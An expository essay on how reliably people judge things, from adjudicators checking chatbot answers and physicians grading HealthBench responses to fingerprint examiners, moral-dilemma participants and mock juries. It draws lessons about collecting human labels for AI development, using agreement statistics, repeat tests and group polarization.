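Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, had chatbot answers checked for errors, which sounds like a more factual judgment than whether a paper deserves a place at a conference, which is partly a matter of taste. They divided 541 answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infections into short sections. Medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers marked errors in the sections, and then a language model, GPT‑5, checked the same sections.

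Cecil and Freedman sent 834 sections to adjudicators, about 95 percent of them because the first readers disagreed with each other or because GPT‑5 disagreed with at least one of them. The adjudicators were 21 medical experts, paid $130 an hour, and 156 fact-checkers, paid $30 an hour. The experts judged each section, then read the earlier comments and could revise their verdict. The fact-checkers had to find published evidence. Most sections had one adjudicator of each kind, but a small subset had two.

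Two medical experts judged 114 sections for errors. Both found an error in 90, neither found one in 2, and they split on 22. They agreed on 81 percent of the sections, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.05. Fact-checkers agreed on 67 percent of 203 sections. They agreed that 118 contained an error and 19 did not, and they split on 66, for an alpha of about 0.15.

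The calculation for the medical experts shows how alpha can be so low. They gave 228 verdicts in all, of which 202 were "error" and 26 were "no error". Two verdicts drawn at random from this collection would differ 20.3 percent of the time. The experts differed on 19.3 percent of the sections, so

α = 1 − 0.193 / 0.203 = 0.05.

The low alpha does not mean that the experts were guessing, because nearly all the easy "no error" cases were missing from the pool. Sections were included because somebody suspected a mistake. If Cecil and Freedman had added 114 plainly correct sections and both experts had passed every one, agreement would have risen only to 90 percent, but alpha would have jumped to 0.80 without any expert changing a verdict. Within the disputed pool, though, the low alpha does mean that one expert's verdict is almost no help in predicting which sections another expert would clear.

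The second expert contradicted 22 of the 26 "no error" verdicts, which is a problem for anyone who treats one adjudicator as final. The table below shows the same calculation for all four sets of judgments.

| Judges | Agreement | Kappa or alpha | Rarer verdict | Second judge contradicts it | Second judge contradicts the commoner verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2014 committees | 74% | 0.33 | accept | 49% | 18% |
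| NeurIPS 2021 committees | 77% | 0.34 | accept | 51% | 15% |
| Medical experts | 81% | 0.05 | no error | 85% | 11% |
| Fact-checkers | 67% | 0.15 | no error | 63% | 22% |

In each row, the raters disagree mostly on items given the rarer verdict. A developer who can get second opinions on only a few items should choose them from that group.

The experts' 81 percent agreement may also be too high, because both adjudicators read the same comments. The experts found an error in 65 percent of their judgments before reading the comments, and in another 20 percent after reading them. Cecil and Freedman warn that a persuasive but mistaken comment could mislead an adjudicator, and it could mislead two adjudicators in the same way. Medical experts and fact-checkers agreed with each other on 73 percent of sections, so the verdict also depends on who adjudicates.

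Adjudication was still a large improvement on the first reading. Pairs of first readers agreed 85 percent of the time, more than either group of adjudicators, but mostly because neither reader had noticed any errors. A first reader caught only 21 percent of the errors, measured against labels that included the medical experts' verdicts, so a developer who chose labels by agreement rate alone would have picked the worst labels, those of the first readers.

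### Experts judging AI output

Other studies of AI output suggest that these levels of disagreement are normal. HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations for testing chatbots, includes 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on whether a response met a stated criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of the 29,511 cases. They answered "met" 77 percent of the time, so kappa is a little under 0.4. The records don't include the time spent on each verdict, so it is unclear how much the physicians deliberated.

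The physicians' general leniency accounted for 2.4 percent of the variance in verdicts, compared with 14 percent among the British hospital reviewers. The criterion accounted for 15.8 percent, and the other 81.8 percent was unexplained. Dropping the most lenient or severe physicians would therefore barely reduce disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas dropped seven outliers, the disagreement rate fell by 0.06 percentage points. As in the hospital study, nobody judged a case twice, so the unexplained variance mixes pattern and occasion noise.

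Raters can spend a long time on a judgment and still disagree. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals compared finished work from their own occupation without being told which pieces were by people and which were by AI. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and the graders had to justify their choices in detail. Pairs of graders agreed 71 percent of the time.

Agreement here is one minus the gap between two graders' answers, where an answer counts as 1 for preferring the AI's work, 0 for preferring the human's and 0.5 for a tie. If one grader calls a tie and the other picks a winner, that counts as half an agreement. Graders who picked winners by flipping a coin would score 50 percent. After an hour of work, the expert graders scored less than halfway between that and perfect agreement.

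*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports almost the same result for another set of expert comparisons. Three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports, and two experts agreed 71.4 percent of the time. Their agreement rate was ten points lower than the medical adjudicators', but their kappa of 0.43 was far above the adjudicators' alpha. Both statistics correct for chance agreement, which was lower here because neither answer was much more common than the other.

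Graders in GDPval agreed most about the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a professional's. The strongest models in the study date from 2025. As AI work gets closer to professional work, the easy comparisons will disappear and agreement will probably fall, even if graders are just as careful.

Raw disagreement rates can also overstate how unreliable careful raters are. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records*, Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2026) had four oncologists answer 500 questions about 100 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Patients at the hospital had a median of 55 documents on file. Two of the four oncologists answered each question independently, and their answers matched directly on 65.2 percent of the questions.

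A senior hematologist then reviewed the rest, and the study excluded 31 questions and kept 143. The two answers were interchangeable in 56 of those, the difference between them was clinically unimportant in 52, and it was clinically important in 12. Moll and colleagues put real expert disagreement at 64 of the 469 remaining questions, or 13.6 percent, well below the 35 percent of answers that failed to match. But this figure leaves out the 31 excluded questions and depends on one person's view of which differences matter.

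In one run, an AI system's answers differed from the adjudicated answers on 115 questions. The same hematologist reviewed these questions again and decided that the adjudicated answer was wrong in 11 cases and that both answers were defensible in 39.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms that human and AI reviewers had made of research papers, nearly ten minutes each. When two scientists judged the same criticism, they agreed on whether it was correct 85.8 percent of the time. Kappa was only 0.28, because the scientists considered most of the criticisms correct, which raises the agreement kappa expects by chance. Gwet's AC1, a statistic that assumes less chance agreement when one answer dominates, was 0.82 for the same judgments.

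The rate of "consensus" among three raters is even easier to misread, because at least two of them will always agree when a question has only two possible answers. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports that at least two of three experts gave the same answer to 92 percent of multiple-choice questions, while alpha was 0.34.

### One rater and the average of many

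The figures so far compare one judgment with another. An average over many raters can be very reliable even when each rater is not. If r is the reliability of a single rating and the raters' errors are independent, the reliability of the average of k ratings is

R = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r),

which statisticians call the Spearman–Brown formula.

*Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (Uehara, 2026) uses an archive in which about 80 trained raters scored the same 140 recordings of spoken English. For fluency, a single rater's scores had a reliability of 0.37, and two raters' scores correlated at 0.39 on average. The average of all 80 raters' scores had a reliability of 0.979. The single-rater figure implies that averaging three raters' scores would give a reliability of about 0.64, that ten would give about 0.86, and that reaching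 0.90 would take 16.

These judgments were fast or close to it, since each recording lasted 90 seconds. The formula also applies to slow judgments, but the 0.37 may not. At Ought's estimate of five hours per slow judgment, 16 raters would need 80 hours for one item. Three raters are more realistic and sometimes enough. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), the reliability of scores for an essay's organization rose from 0.62 for one reader to 0.83 for the average of three. The reliability of creativity scores stayed low even with three readers.

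The assumption of independent errors may fail when raters work together. Cortes and Lawrence modeled each reviewer's score as the sum of the paper's shared quality (variance 1.28), the reviewer's general leniency (0.24) and the reviewer's particular opinion of the paper (1.27). Once they removed leniency, about half of the remaining variance came from opinions that other reviewers did not share, which implies a correlation of 0.50 between two individual reviewers' scores.

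If reviewers' opinions were independent, the average scores of two three-person committees should correlate at about 0.75, but the actual correlation was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.065. Cortes and Lawrence treat 0.55 as a good match for 0.50, but the 0.50 applies to single reviewers, not to averages of three. Their own simulation, which used three independent reviewers, also predicted that 61 to 63 percent of accepted papers would be accepted again in a rerun, but only half were. Reviewers on the same committee may have influenced one another, so their three scores carried less information than three independent scores would. This is another reason to record private verdicts before any discussion.

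### What raises agreement

Training helps raters use a rating form in the same way, but it doesn't remove all disagreement. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), experts rated conversations for skill in resolving conflicts and managing projects. After several rounds of calibration, their agreement, measured by kappa, still ranged only from 0.45 to 0.64.

Asking a narrower question can make a bigger difference to agreement. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), three people rated a chatbot that answers students' questions about policies. Their alpha was 0.89 on whether an answer was grounded in the source documents but 0.69 on whether it was correct. The scientists in the study by Kim and colleagues agreed 85.8 percent of the time on whether a criticism was correct but 59.9 percent on how significant it was. Part of this gap arises because significance had three levels and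 correctness had two. The oncologists' kappa fell from 0.69 on questions they could answer from a single record to 0.57 on questions that required weighing criteria across many records.

Supplying missing information also seems to help raters agree. The physicians in HealthBench split on 28.0 percent of cases where a separate group of physicians had judged that context was missing or the wording was ambiguous. They split on 13.2 percent of cases with no uncertainty and 13.4 percent of cases where the medicine itself was uncertain. So doctors can agree on how a chatbot should handle an open medical question if the question is clear. But these categories explained only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement, so clarifying every unclear case would leave most of the disagreement.

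Raters also need to divide a broad question in the same way. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) describes a business case that received scores from 0 to 100 percent from graders using different rubrics. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that something similar happens at NeurIPS, where each reviewer privately decides how much rigor, clarity, originality and significance count toward a single score. They suggest scoring each quality separately and having the program committee agree on how to combine the scores.

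However, a rubric can produce agreement by changing the question. If a rule made Alice and Bob use dollars unadjusted for inflation, they would agree on whether nominal spending fell, but that may not be what either of them means by cutting government. Cortes and Lawrence give a more extreme example, in which two committees accept papers based on how many references they contain, making decisions that are perfectly consistent but worthless.

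The medical study has a more realistic case. Cecil and Freedman had told the first readers that they did not need to verify citations, but many readers marked false ones as errors anyway, and so did adjudicators. A rule excluding citations might well have made the labels more consistent, but raters would then have had to pass an answer that supports its medical advice with an invented article. Cecil and Freedman likewise warn that tighter guidelines could make "accuracy" too narrow to match what people ordinarily mean by correct.

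Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether clarifying a rubric to make judges agree more also brings their verdicts closer to those of experts. Five AI judges scored texts under a rubric, an editing model rewrote the clauses they disagreed about most, and the judges scored the texts again. For news summaries, agreement among the judges (alpha) rose by 0.069. Rewriting the same number of other clauses produced almost no gain, so the gain depended on targeting the disputed ones. But the judges' agreement with human experts did not detectably change (−0.007, with a 95 percent interval from −0.037 to 0.021). For medical conversations and chat dialogues, neither kind of agreement clearly improved.

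Human raters might respond differently, since they can recognize when a rule leads to a silly verdict, but the same design would work for them. A developer can have other people judge a held-out set of items at length without the rubric, and compare their verdicts with the rubric-based ones before and after each revision. If the raters using the rubric agree more with each other but no more with the people who deliberated without it, the revision has probably only narrowed the question raters are answering.

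## How far the same person agrees with themselves later

Neither the hospital reviewers nor the HealthBench physicians judged any case twice, so some of their disagreements may have arisen because a person would have judged the same case differently on another day. Repeat tests measure how often people change their verdicts.

### Running a repeat test

Raters should not be able to recognize repeated cases. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) mixed a few repeated choices between two patients with dozens of new ones, randomly switched the patients' positions on the screen, and shuffled the rows of information about them. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) changed the names of the people in its moral dilemmas. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues,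 2012) gave examiners prints they had seen months before without telling them.

Disguising a repeated item by altering a detail works only if that detail doesn't affect the rater's choice. A rater who tends to pick the answer on the left, for example, will look inconsistent when the sides are swapped. Repeating a few items with the layout unchanged would show how much of the inconsistency comes from position.

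The gap between a person's first and second ratings can be anything from minutes to months. It was very short in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). Eight annotators rated how similar pairs of chatbot answers were on a five-point scale, and each saw three pairs again in the same sitting, in reversed order and after at least 12 other items. They gave the same rating in 16 of 24 repeats for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and were never off by more than one point. Yet different annotators agreed with each other least about meaning (alpha 0.33). Each annotator may have had a personal but steady idea of what counts as the same meaning, or may have remembered their earlier ratings.

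Measured consistency is inflated when raters remember their earlier answers. Suppose a rater remembers and repeats a third of their earlier answers, and would agree with themselves on 76 percent of the rest. Measured agreement will then be 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.76, or 84 percent. A longer gap between sessions makes remembering less likely, but it also gives the rater time to learn something or think the matter over, and a simple agreement rate counts a well-reasoned change of mind as noise.

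A third session helps to tell wavering from a change of mind. Suppose a rater who wavers on a yes-or-no question gives their usual answer with probability p, independently each time. The first two answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p). The rater changes and then changes back with probability p²(1 − p) + p(1 − p)², or p(1 − p). So half of all changes will reverse in the third session, whatever the value of p. If every change were a settled change of mind, almost none would reverse.

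Raters are more likely to remember a verdict they spent hours on, so repeat tests of slow judgments need gaps of months. It also makes sense to ask raters afterwards which items they recognized.

### Choosing who gets a kidney

Boerstler and colleagues recruited 30 people for a first study and 82 for a second through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Participants chose which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. They made 60 choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the first study, the patients differed in decades of life gained, number of dependent children, past drinking and criminal record. In the second, they differed in years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, expected working hours after the transplant and obesity.

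Participants judged the same six cases in every session, once per session in the first study and twice in the second. The researchers designed three to be easy and three to divide people. In one of the divisive cases, Patient A would gain 25 years of life and had waited five years. Patient B would gain 20 years but had waited seven, and would be able to work 30 hours a week instead of 10.

The results cover only the 19 and 52 participants who answered at least 300 of the 600 questions. People who stay with a repetitive survey that long may be more consistent than those who quit.

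Boerstler and colleagues measured stability as the share of a participant's choices that went to the patient they chose more often. This share can't fall below 50 percent. Someone who tossed a coin all 20 times would score about 59 percent on average, because one side usually comes up more often than the other.

Stability was about 99 percent on the easy cases in both studies. On the other three cases in the first study, it was 90 to 95 percent, although only one of those cases divided participants as much as intended. In the second study, it was 86 to 88 percent. Individual participants ranged from 50 to 100 percent on the contested cases, and only five of the 52 never changed their answer on any of the six.

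These figures measure how often a participant makes their usual choice, so they aren't directly comparable with the lower-sounding agreement rates in the previous section. A participant who makes their usual choice 86 percent of the time gives the same answer on two occasions with probability 0.86² + 0.14², or about 76 percent. The group average is slightly higher, by twice the variance of stability across participants, because some participants hardly ever change their answer. The last two columns below are calculated from the published splits, averages and standard deviations for the second study.

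| Contested case | Split between the two patients | Average stability | Same person agrees on two occasions | Two different people agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 63 to 37 | 85.8% | 80% | 53% |
| Second | 53 to 47 | 86.4% | 81% | 50% |
| Third | 72 to 28 | 87.9% | 83% | 60% |

So people agreed with themselves much more than with each other. For answers with two options, dividing the rate at which people disagree with themselves by the rate at which they disagree with others gives the share of the variance on that case that comes from occasion noise. Here it is about 40 percent. The other 60 percent comes from lasting differences between participants, which repeat sessions would not average out.

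Boerstler and colleagues also looked at the choices that did not repeat. They trained a separate model on each participant's choices from each session, then used the models to predict the choice between every possible pair of patients. With random forests, a standard machine-learning method, two models of the same person agreed on 81 percent of pairs in the first study and 80 percent in the second. Part of the disagreement comes from training each model on at most 60 choices. Even models trained on choices generated from a fixed rule agreed on only 88 to 89 percent of pairs.

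They conclude from the remaining gap that participants changed how they decided from session to session. But the gap could also have arisen simply because the fixed rule's choices contain no slips, which makes them easier to learn from. Someone who applied one policy throughout but wavered on close calls would also produce models that agreed less than 88 percent of the time.

The study also found that models of different people agreed on 75 and 73 percent of pairs, about six points less than models of the same person. This gap probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with each other, because the researchers trained the models of different people on all of each participant's sessions, which gave those models up to ten times as much data.

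The study's main limitation here is that participants decided quickly. In the second study, the median time for each of the six repeated cases was between 5 and 7 seconds. The results show that quick moral choices waver, but a person who spent an hour on the same two patients might be either more consistent or less.

The response times also don't show whether thinking longer makes people inconsistent, because nobody assigned the participants more or less time. In all three contested cases, participants took longer when they departed from their usual choice, for example 13.7 seconds on average instead of 9.1 in the second case. But a close call can both slow people down and make them more likely to change their answer.

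The data fit that explanation. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature and used the weights to score the patients. Participants' choices were less stable when the two patients' scores were closer, with a correlation of 0.43 between score difference and stability on the contested cases. A participant who sees the patients as equal may have no settled view but still has to pick one of them.

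### Reversals in moral dilemmas and chatbot preferences

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong used six dilemmas in which an agent could sacrifice one person to save five. The 288 participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the agent should do it, and answered again six to eight days later. On average, 14 percent of them moved to the opposite side of the scale, with a range of 8 to 20 percent depending on the dilemma. The average reversal covered 3.6 points, which is more than a small adjustment around the middle.

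On average, 14 percent of participants reversed their judgment on each dilemma, but more than half reversed at least one of their six judgments, and few reversed more than two. Removing a handful of erratic raters would therefore not have solved the inconsistency.

A third session, with 241 of the same people, tested whether the reversals were reasoned changes of mind, which should last. But the odds of a reversal between the second and third sessions were about five times higher for people who had already reversed themselves on that dilemma, and a second reversal put them back on their original side.

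Participants' own reports also support this. Nearly half said they had thought about the dilemmas or discussed them with someone between sessions, but only 16 percent said this had changed their mind about any of them. Those who said so made 19 percent of the reversals between the first two sessions. The share that came from reconsidering may be lower, since some of their reversals could have been on dilemmas they had not reconsidered.

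These judgments were probably quick too, since participants earned a dollar for each of the first two sessions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also acknowledge that people may not take invented dilemmas as seriously as real ones.

Preferences between chatbot answers are closer to what developers collect. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on stored information about the participant and the other did not. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of these comparisons again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68 percent of the time.

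Participants agreed with their earlier choice 74 percent of the time when they had first called one answer much better, and 59 percent of the time when they had called it slightly better. Even if all 75 comparisons were independent, the 95 percent interval for the overall rate would run from about 57 to 79 percent, and the real uncertainty is larger because the comparisons came from only ten people. Participants spent roughly half an hour preparing a personal profile and making 15 comparisons, so they had at most about two minutes per comparison.

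The researchers responded by testing their models only on pairs where one answer was much better. This gives a cleaner test, but the scores don't measure how well a model predicts close calls, where people agree with themselves least.

### Experts who judge old cases again

Fingerprint examination is slower and more careful than these surveys, though it relies more on trained perception than on research or argument. An examiner first decides whether a print from a crime scene is good enough to use, then compares it with a print from a known person. The examiner then concludes that the same finger left both prints, that different fingers did, or that the evidence is inconclusive.

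Ulery and colleagues had 72 fingerprint examiners each rejudge 25 pairs of prints they had first judged about seven months earlier. On randomly chosen pairs, the examiners repeated their verdict about 90 percent of the time when the prints came from the same finger and 86 percent when they did not. Most changes were to or from an inconclusive verdict, so examiners rarely reversed a firm conclusion.

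The 90 percent leaves out pairs that the examiner had at first wrongly judged to come from different fingers. The researchers retested 226 of those errors separately, and examiners repeated only 30 percent of them. Including such errors at their original rate would lower the figure for same-finger pairs to about 87 percent.

Examiners repeated so few of their errors that a second look by the same person would have caught 70 percent of them. Ulery and colleagues estimate that a different examiner would have caught 81 percent, partly because some examiners make this mistake much more often than others. A developer who can get only one more judgment of an item is therefore likely to catch more errors by using a new rater.

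Examiners also had a fair idea of which decisions they were less likely to repeat. They repeated 92 percent of their identifications on pairs they had rated as obvious, easy or of medium difficulty, but 69 percent on pairs rated as difficult or very difficult. For exclusions, the figures were 88 and 70 percent. Asking raters how hard each item was takes seconds and would help a developer choose which items to have judged again.

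The length of the gap made little difference. Some crime-scene prints appeared twice in the original test, typically a week apart, and examiners made the same decision about whether such a print could support an identification 92 percent of the time. After seven months, they did so 90 percent of the time. Most of the inconsistency therefore appeared within days, so gradual changes in skill or opinion can't easily explain it.

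On pairs of prints from different fingers, examiners disagreed with themselves about 70 percent as often as they disagreed with each other. For the contested kidney cases, the figure was about 40 percent. The examiners shared a craft and wavered over borderline evidence, while the kidney participants probably also differed in what they valued. Because the ratio differs between tasks, a developer needs repeat judgments on the specific task.

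Pathologists show a similar gap between clear and borderline cases. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*, a study of a new imaging method, cites earlier figures for pathologists who reread the same breast biopsies months later. They repeated their diagnosis in 92 percent of cases of invasive cancer and 84 percent of cases of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer confined to the milk ducts. They did so in 53 percent of cases of benign tissue with abnormal cells, a category between healthy tissue and cancer.

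*Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer* reports higher figures for pathologists on a course about measuring a protein in tumor samples. They scored 15 samples on two successive days, and a pathologist's two scores for a sample fell on the same side of one cutoff 96 percent of the time and of another 91 percent of the time. Because the readings were only a day apart, some of this agreement may come from memory.

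### Whether deliberation makes answers steadier

Deliberation could make people agree with themselves more or less often. A rater who considers ten arguments should depend less on whichever one came to mind first, just as an average of ten measurements varies less than a single measurement. But the result of research can also depend on which source a person finds first. If a fact-checker happens to open an inflation-adjusted table of Massachusetts budgets, every later step may build on it, and another session that starts from a different table could end with the opposite verdict. Long deliberation also leaves memories and a sense of commitment, which could make a person repeat an answer without having better grounds for it.

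The closest experiment concerns the order in which people read moral cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* that order influenced professional philosophers about as much as other people. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, they then tested whether reflection would reduce this effect in 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

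All participants judged two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one. In one version, the protagonist flips a switch to divert the boxcar. In the other, he or she pushes a hiker into its path or drops a person through a trapdoor. Half of the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and imagine other versions of the case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They spent a median of 98 seconds on the first case, while the other participants spent 49.

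The order in which people saw the cases still affected their verdicts. People who saw the switch case first gave it an average of 3.2 on a seven-point scale of moral badness, and people who saw it second gave it 4.2. Among those who compared it with the push, 24 percent rated the two cases equally bad when the switch came first, and 45 percent did when it came second. Reflection made people less likely overall to rate the two cases the same (39 percent versus 54), but the researchers found no sign that it reduced the effects of order, even among philosophers.

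The order effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about the trolley problem. There were fewer of them, so this comparison is less precise, but it suggests that asking raters whether their views are settled is a poor substitute for testing them again.

This experiment is only indirect evidence about repeat sessions, partly because 98 seconds is much shorter than an hour of research. Also, each participant saw the cases in only one order, so the results show that the group's average depends on order, but not how many individuals would have changed their answers. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong make this second objection to earlier research on the wording of moral questions, nearly all of which compared different people.

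The other studies add little evidence on whether deliberation makes judgments more stable. When Boerstler and colleagues kept only the answers that took at least 9 seconds, average stability in their second study was 92 percent, compared with 93 percent for all answers. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested participants for reflective and open-minded thinking, and the scores barely predicted who would reverse themselves. The fingerprint examiners were fairly consistent, but they were trained experts doing a different task, so their consistency can't be attributed to deliberation. None of these studies randomly assigned people more or less time and then asked them the same questions again.

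Such an experiment would be simple to design but would take many hours to run. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in self-agreement from 76 to 86 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level, researchers would need about 240 repeated judgments in each group, and more if they came from only a few people. At Ought's estimate of five hours per slow judgment, the slow group would need 2,400 hours to make each judgment twice. If each judgment took one hour, about as long as the GDPval graders spent on each comparison, the group would need 480 hours.

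## How the format of deliberation changes the verdict

Each choice in a deliberation format, such as whether raters talk to one another or what scale they use, can shift all verdicts in one direction or widen the differences between groups judging the same item. A shift changes what a model learns, however consistent the groups are. For example, if groups punish more harshly than individuals, a model trained on group verdicts will be harsher too. Wider differences make the labels less reliable, because the verdict depends more on which group judged the item.

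### Agreement within and between groups

Group discussion usually brings people closer together, but their agreement may not mean that the answer is reliable. Suppose 60 percent of possible raters would call a certain claim false. Two raters chosen at random will then agree 52 percent of the time. If raters instead discuss the claim in groups of five until everyone accepts the initial majority view, every group ends up unanimous. But 68 percent of the groups settle on "false" and 32 percent on "true", so two separate groups agree only 57 percent of the time, slightly more often than two individual raters.

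Agreement between groups is what matters if the label is supposed to hold for people who didn't take part in the discussion. Researchers can measure it only by giving the same items to groups that never meet, as the NeurIPS organizers did with their duplicate committees. To find out what discussion contributed, they also need to record each person's private judgment before it begins.

### Five hundred mock juries

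A large experiment on punitive damages met both conditions. In *Are Juries Less Erratic than Individuals?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman sorted 3,048 jury-eligible citizens of Phoenix, Arizona, into 509 juries. Six juries had five members, and the rest had six. Each jury considered one of 15 personal injury cases. In one, a five-year-old girl swallowed most of a bottle of allergy pills because its childproof cap was faulty, and the manufacturer had knowingly ignored a federal rule on safety caps. The company already owed $200,000 in compensation, and the jury had to decide how much to punish it beyond that. The compensation and the size of the company were the same in every case.

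Jurors watched an actor read out the case, read it themselves and privately recorded a judgment. They then had 30 minutes to reach a unanimous verdict. Some juries first chose an amount of money and others first rated the deserved punishment from 0 (none) to 8 (extremely severe). Afterwards, everyone repeated the private judgment and the group verdict on the other scale.

Within the time limit, 91 percent of juries agreed on a punishment rating and 82 percent agreed on an amount. The analysis covers only the 401 juries that agreed on both. The 108 excluded juries probably include many whose members were furthest apart, so the results may overstate how consistent the juries were.

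Schkade and colleagues measured how well separate juries agreed by picking one jury at random for each of the 15 cases, picking a second set the same way, and correlating the two sets of verdicts. Over many such pairs of sets, the typical correlation was 0.69 for punishment ratings but only 0.24 for dollar awards. Punishment ratings from one set predicted the other set's dollar awards slightly better (0.33) than dollar awards from the first set did.

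Juries that gave the same punishment rating could still award very different amounts of money. Among the 90 juries that gave a rating of 4, or "substantial", the lowest tenth awarded $200,000 or less and the highest tenth awarded $5 million or more. The largest award was $100 million.

Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998), in *Shared outrage and erratic awards*, had already found the same pattern in people who judged alone, so discussion did not create this problem. These people largely agreed about how outrageous the company's behavior was and how severely to punish it, but not about the dollar amount. Dollars have a minimum of zero, no maximum, and no reference point for which amount counts as severe, so two equally angry jurors can write down $500,000 and $10 million. People's ratings of the loudness of tones also vary widely when they can use any numbers they like, and vary much less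 when the experimenter fixes the number for one tone.

Much of the inconsistency in dollar awards comes from a few enormous ones. Differences between cases explained 10 percent of the variance in the juries' awards, but 54 percent of the variance in the logarithms of those awards, about the same as for the punishment ratings (53 percent). Taking logarithms makes the step from $100,000 to $1 million as large as the step from $1 million to $10 million, so the largest awards no longer dominate. A developer who already has labels on an open-ended scale could therefore recover a lot of information by training a model to predict the logarithms of those labels.

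### How discussion changed the awards

Discussion made awards larger. In the allergy-pill case, the median juror privately chose $1 million and the median jury awarded $4 million. Juries gave about five times as much as individuals in the five cases with the highest awards, and about twice as much in the middle five. Awards in the lowest five hardly changed. In 21 percent of juries, the verdict was at least as high as the highest figure any member had chosen beforehand. An average of the members' private figures can't exceed the highest one, so the discussion must have changed what jurors thought or were willing to accept.

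The juries' awards also varied more than the median awards of their members, with a standard deviation of $14.1 million compared with $2.7 million. The standard deviation was larger in each of the 15 cases. For punishment ratings, it increased much less, from 2.00 to 2.37.

Schkade and colleagues argue that the extra spread came mainly from the higher level of the awards and relatively little from randomness in the discussion. On an open-ended scale, larger averages normally go with larger standard deviations. If every jury multiplied its members' typical award by four, the standard deviation would also quadruple, with no added randomness. Schkade and colleagues plotted the standard deviation of awards in each case against the average, and juries and individuals fell on almost the same line.

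This argument comes from a preliminary draft whose own figures support only part of it. The draft compares six-person juries with individual jurors, but six people should be more consistent than one. The table below instead compares juries with the average of six private judgments, which is fairer. Each entry is the share of variance that comes from differences between cases. The middle column applies the Spearman–Brown formula to the figures for one juror.

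| | One juror | Average of six independent jurors | Jury after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment rating | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Logarithm of dollar award | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Dollar award | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

The middle row is the most informative because multiplying all awards by the same number doesn't affect it. Juries were more consistent than single jurors but less consistent than the average of six independent jurors' answers would have been. Discussion therefore seems to have lost some of the benefit of having six people. The size of the loss is uncertain, because another estimate of jury consistency on punishment ratings, the correlation of 0.69 between sets of juries, is much closer to 0.76. In the bottom row, juries seem to do slightly better than averaging, but the figure for one juror is so small that rounding makes the comparison unreliable.

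Exxon paid for the research while it was fighting a large punitive award, so it had an interest in evidence that juries are erratic. Schkade and colleagues acknowledge the support and say that Exxon bears no responsibility for the analysis. When the US Supreme Court later overturned $2.5 billion in punitive damages against the company, Justice David Souter declined in a footnote to rely on the Exxon-funded studies, according to ABA Journal's *Souter’s ‘Great Mystery Footnote’ Disses Exxon-Funded Research*. The funding is a good reason to want an independent replication, especially of the dollar results. There is no obvious reason for it to cast doubt on the finding that jurors agreed fairly well about punishment, since that finding is of little use to a company hoping to discredit juries.

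### Group polarization

The punishment ratings are an example of group polarization, the tendency of a group to move further in the direction its members already leaned. Juries rated the most serious cases more severely than their members had, and the mildest cases less severely. In the older studies that Schkade and colleagues review, white Americans inclined toward racial prejudice became less willing to blame white racism for the conditions of Black Americans after discussing the question together, while those who were not became more willing.

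Psychologists have two main explanations for why discussion pushes a group further in the direction it already leans, and there is good evidence for both. The first is social comparison. People like to see themselves as a little bolder, fairer or more generous than average, and when they learn where the average is, they move past it. The second is that a group leaning one way will think of more arguments for that side. Each member has heard only some of these arguments before, so they hear new reasons to go further.

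Polarization may sometimes improve the verdict if it comes from new arguments, but there's no reason to expect an improvement if it comes from social comparison. Social comparison also doesn't require discussion. Experiments have found that simply showing people what others think can produce the shift, so a rating form that displays earlier verdicts could polarize raters who never meet.

Deliberation doesn't always polarize a group. Groups drawn equally from two opposite camps tend to move toward the middle, and a group can reverse direction if someone offers a persuasive new argument for the other side. The effect on the punishment scale was also modest. The largest change in average rating was 0.9 points out of 8, in the case of a disabled man injured by a faulty wheelchair lift.

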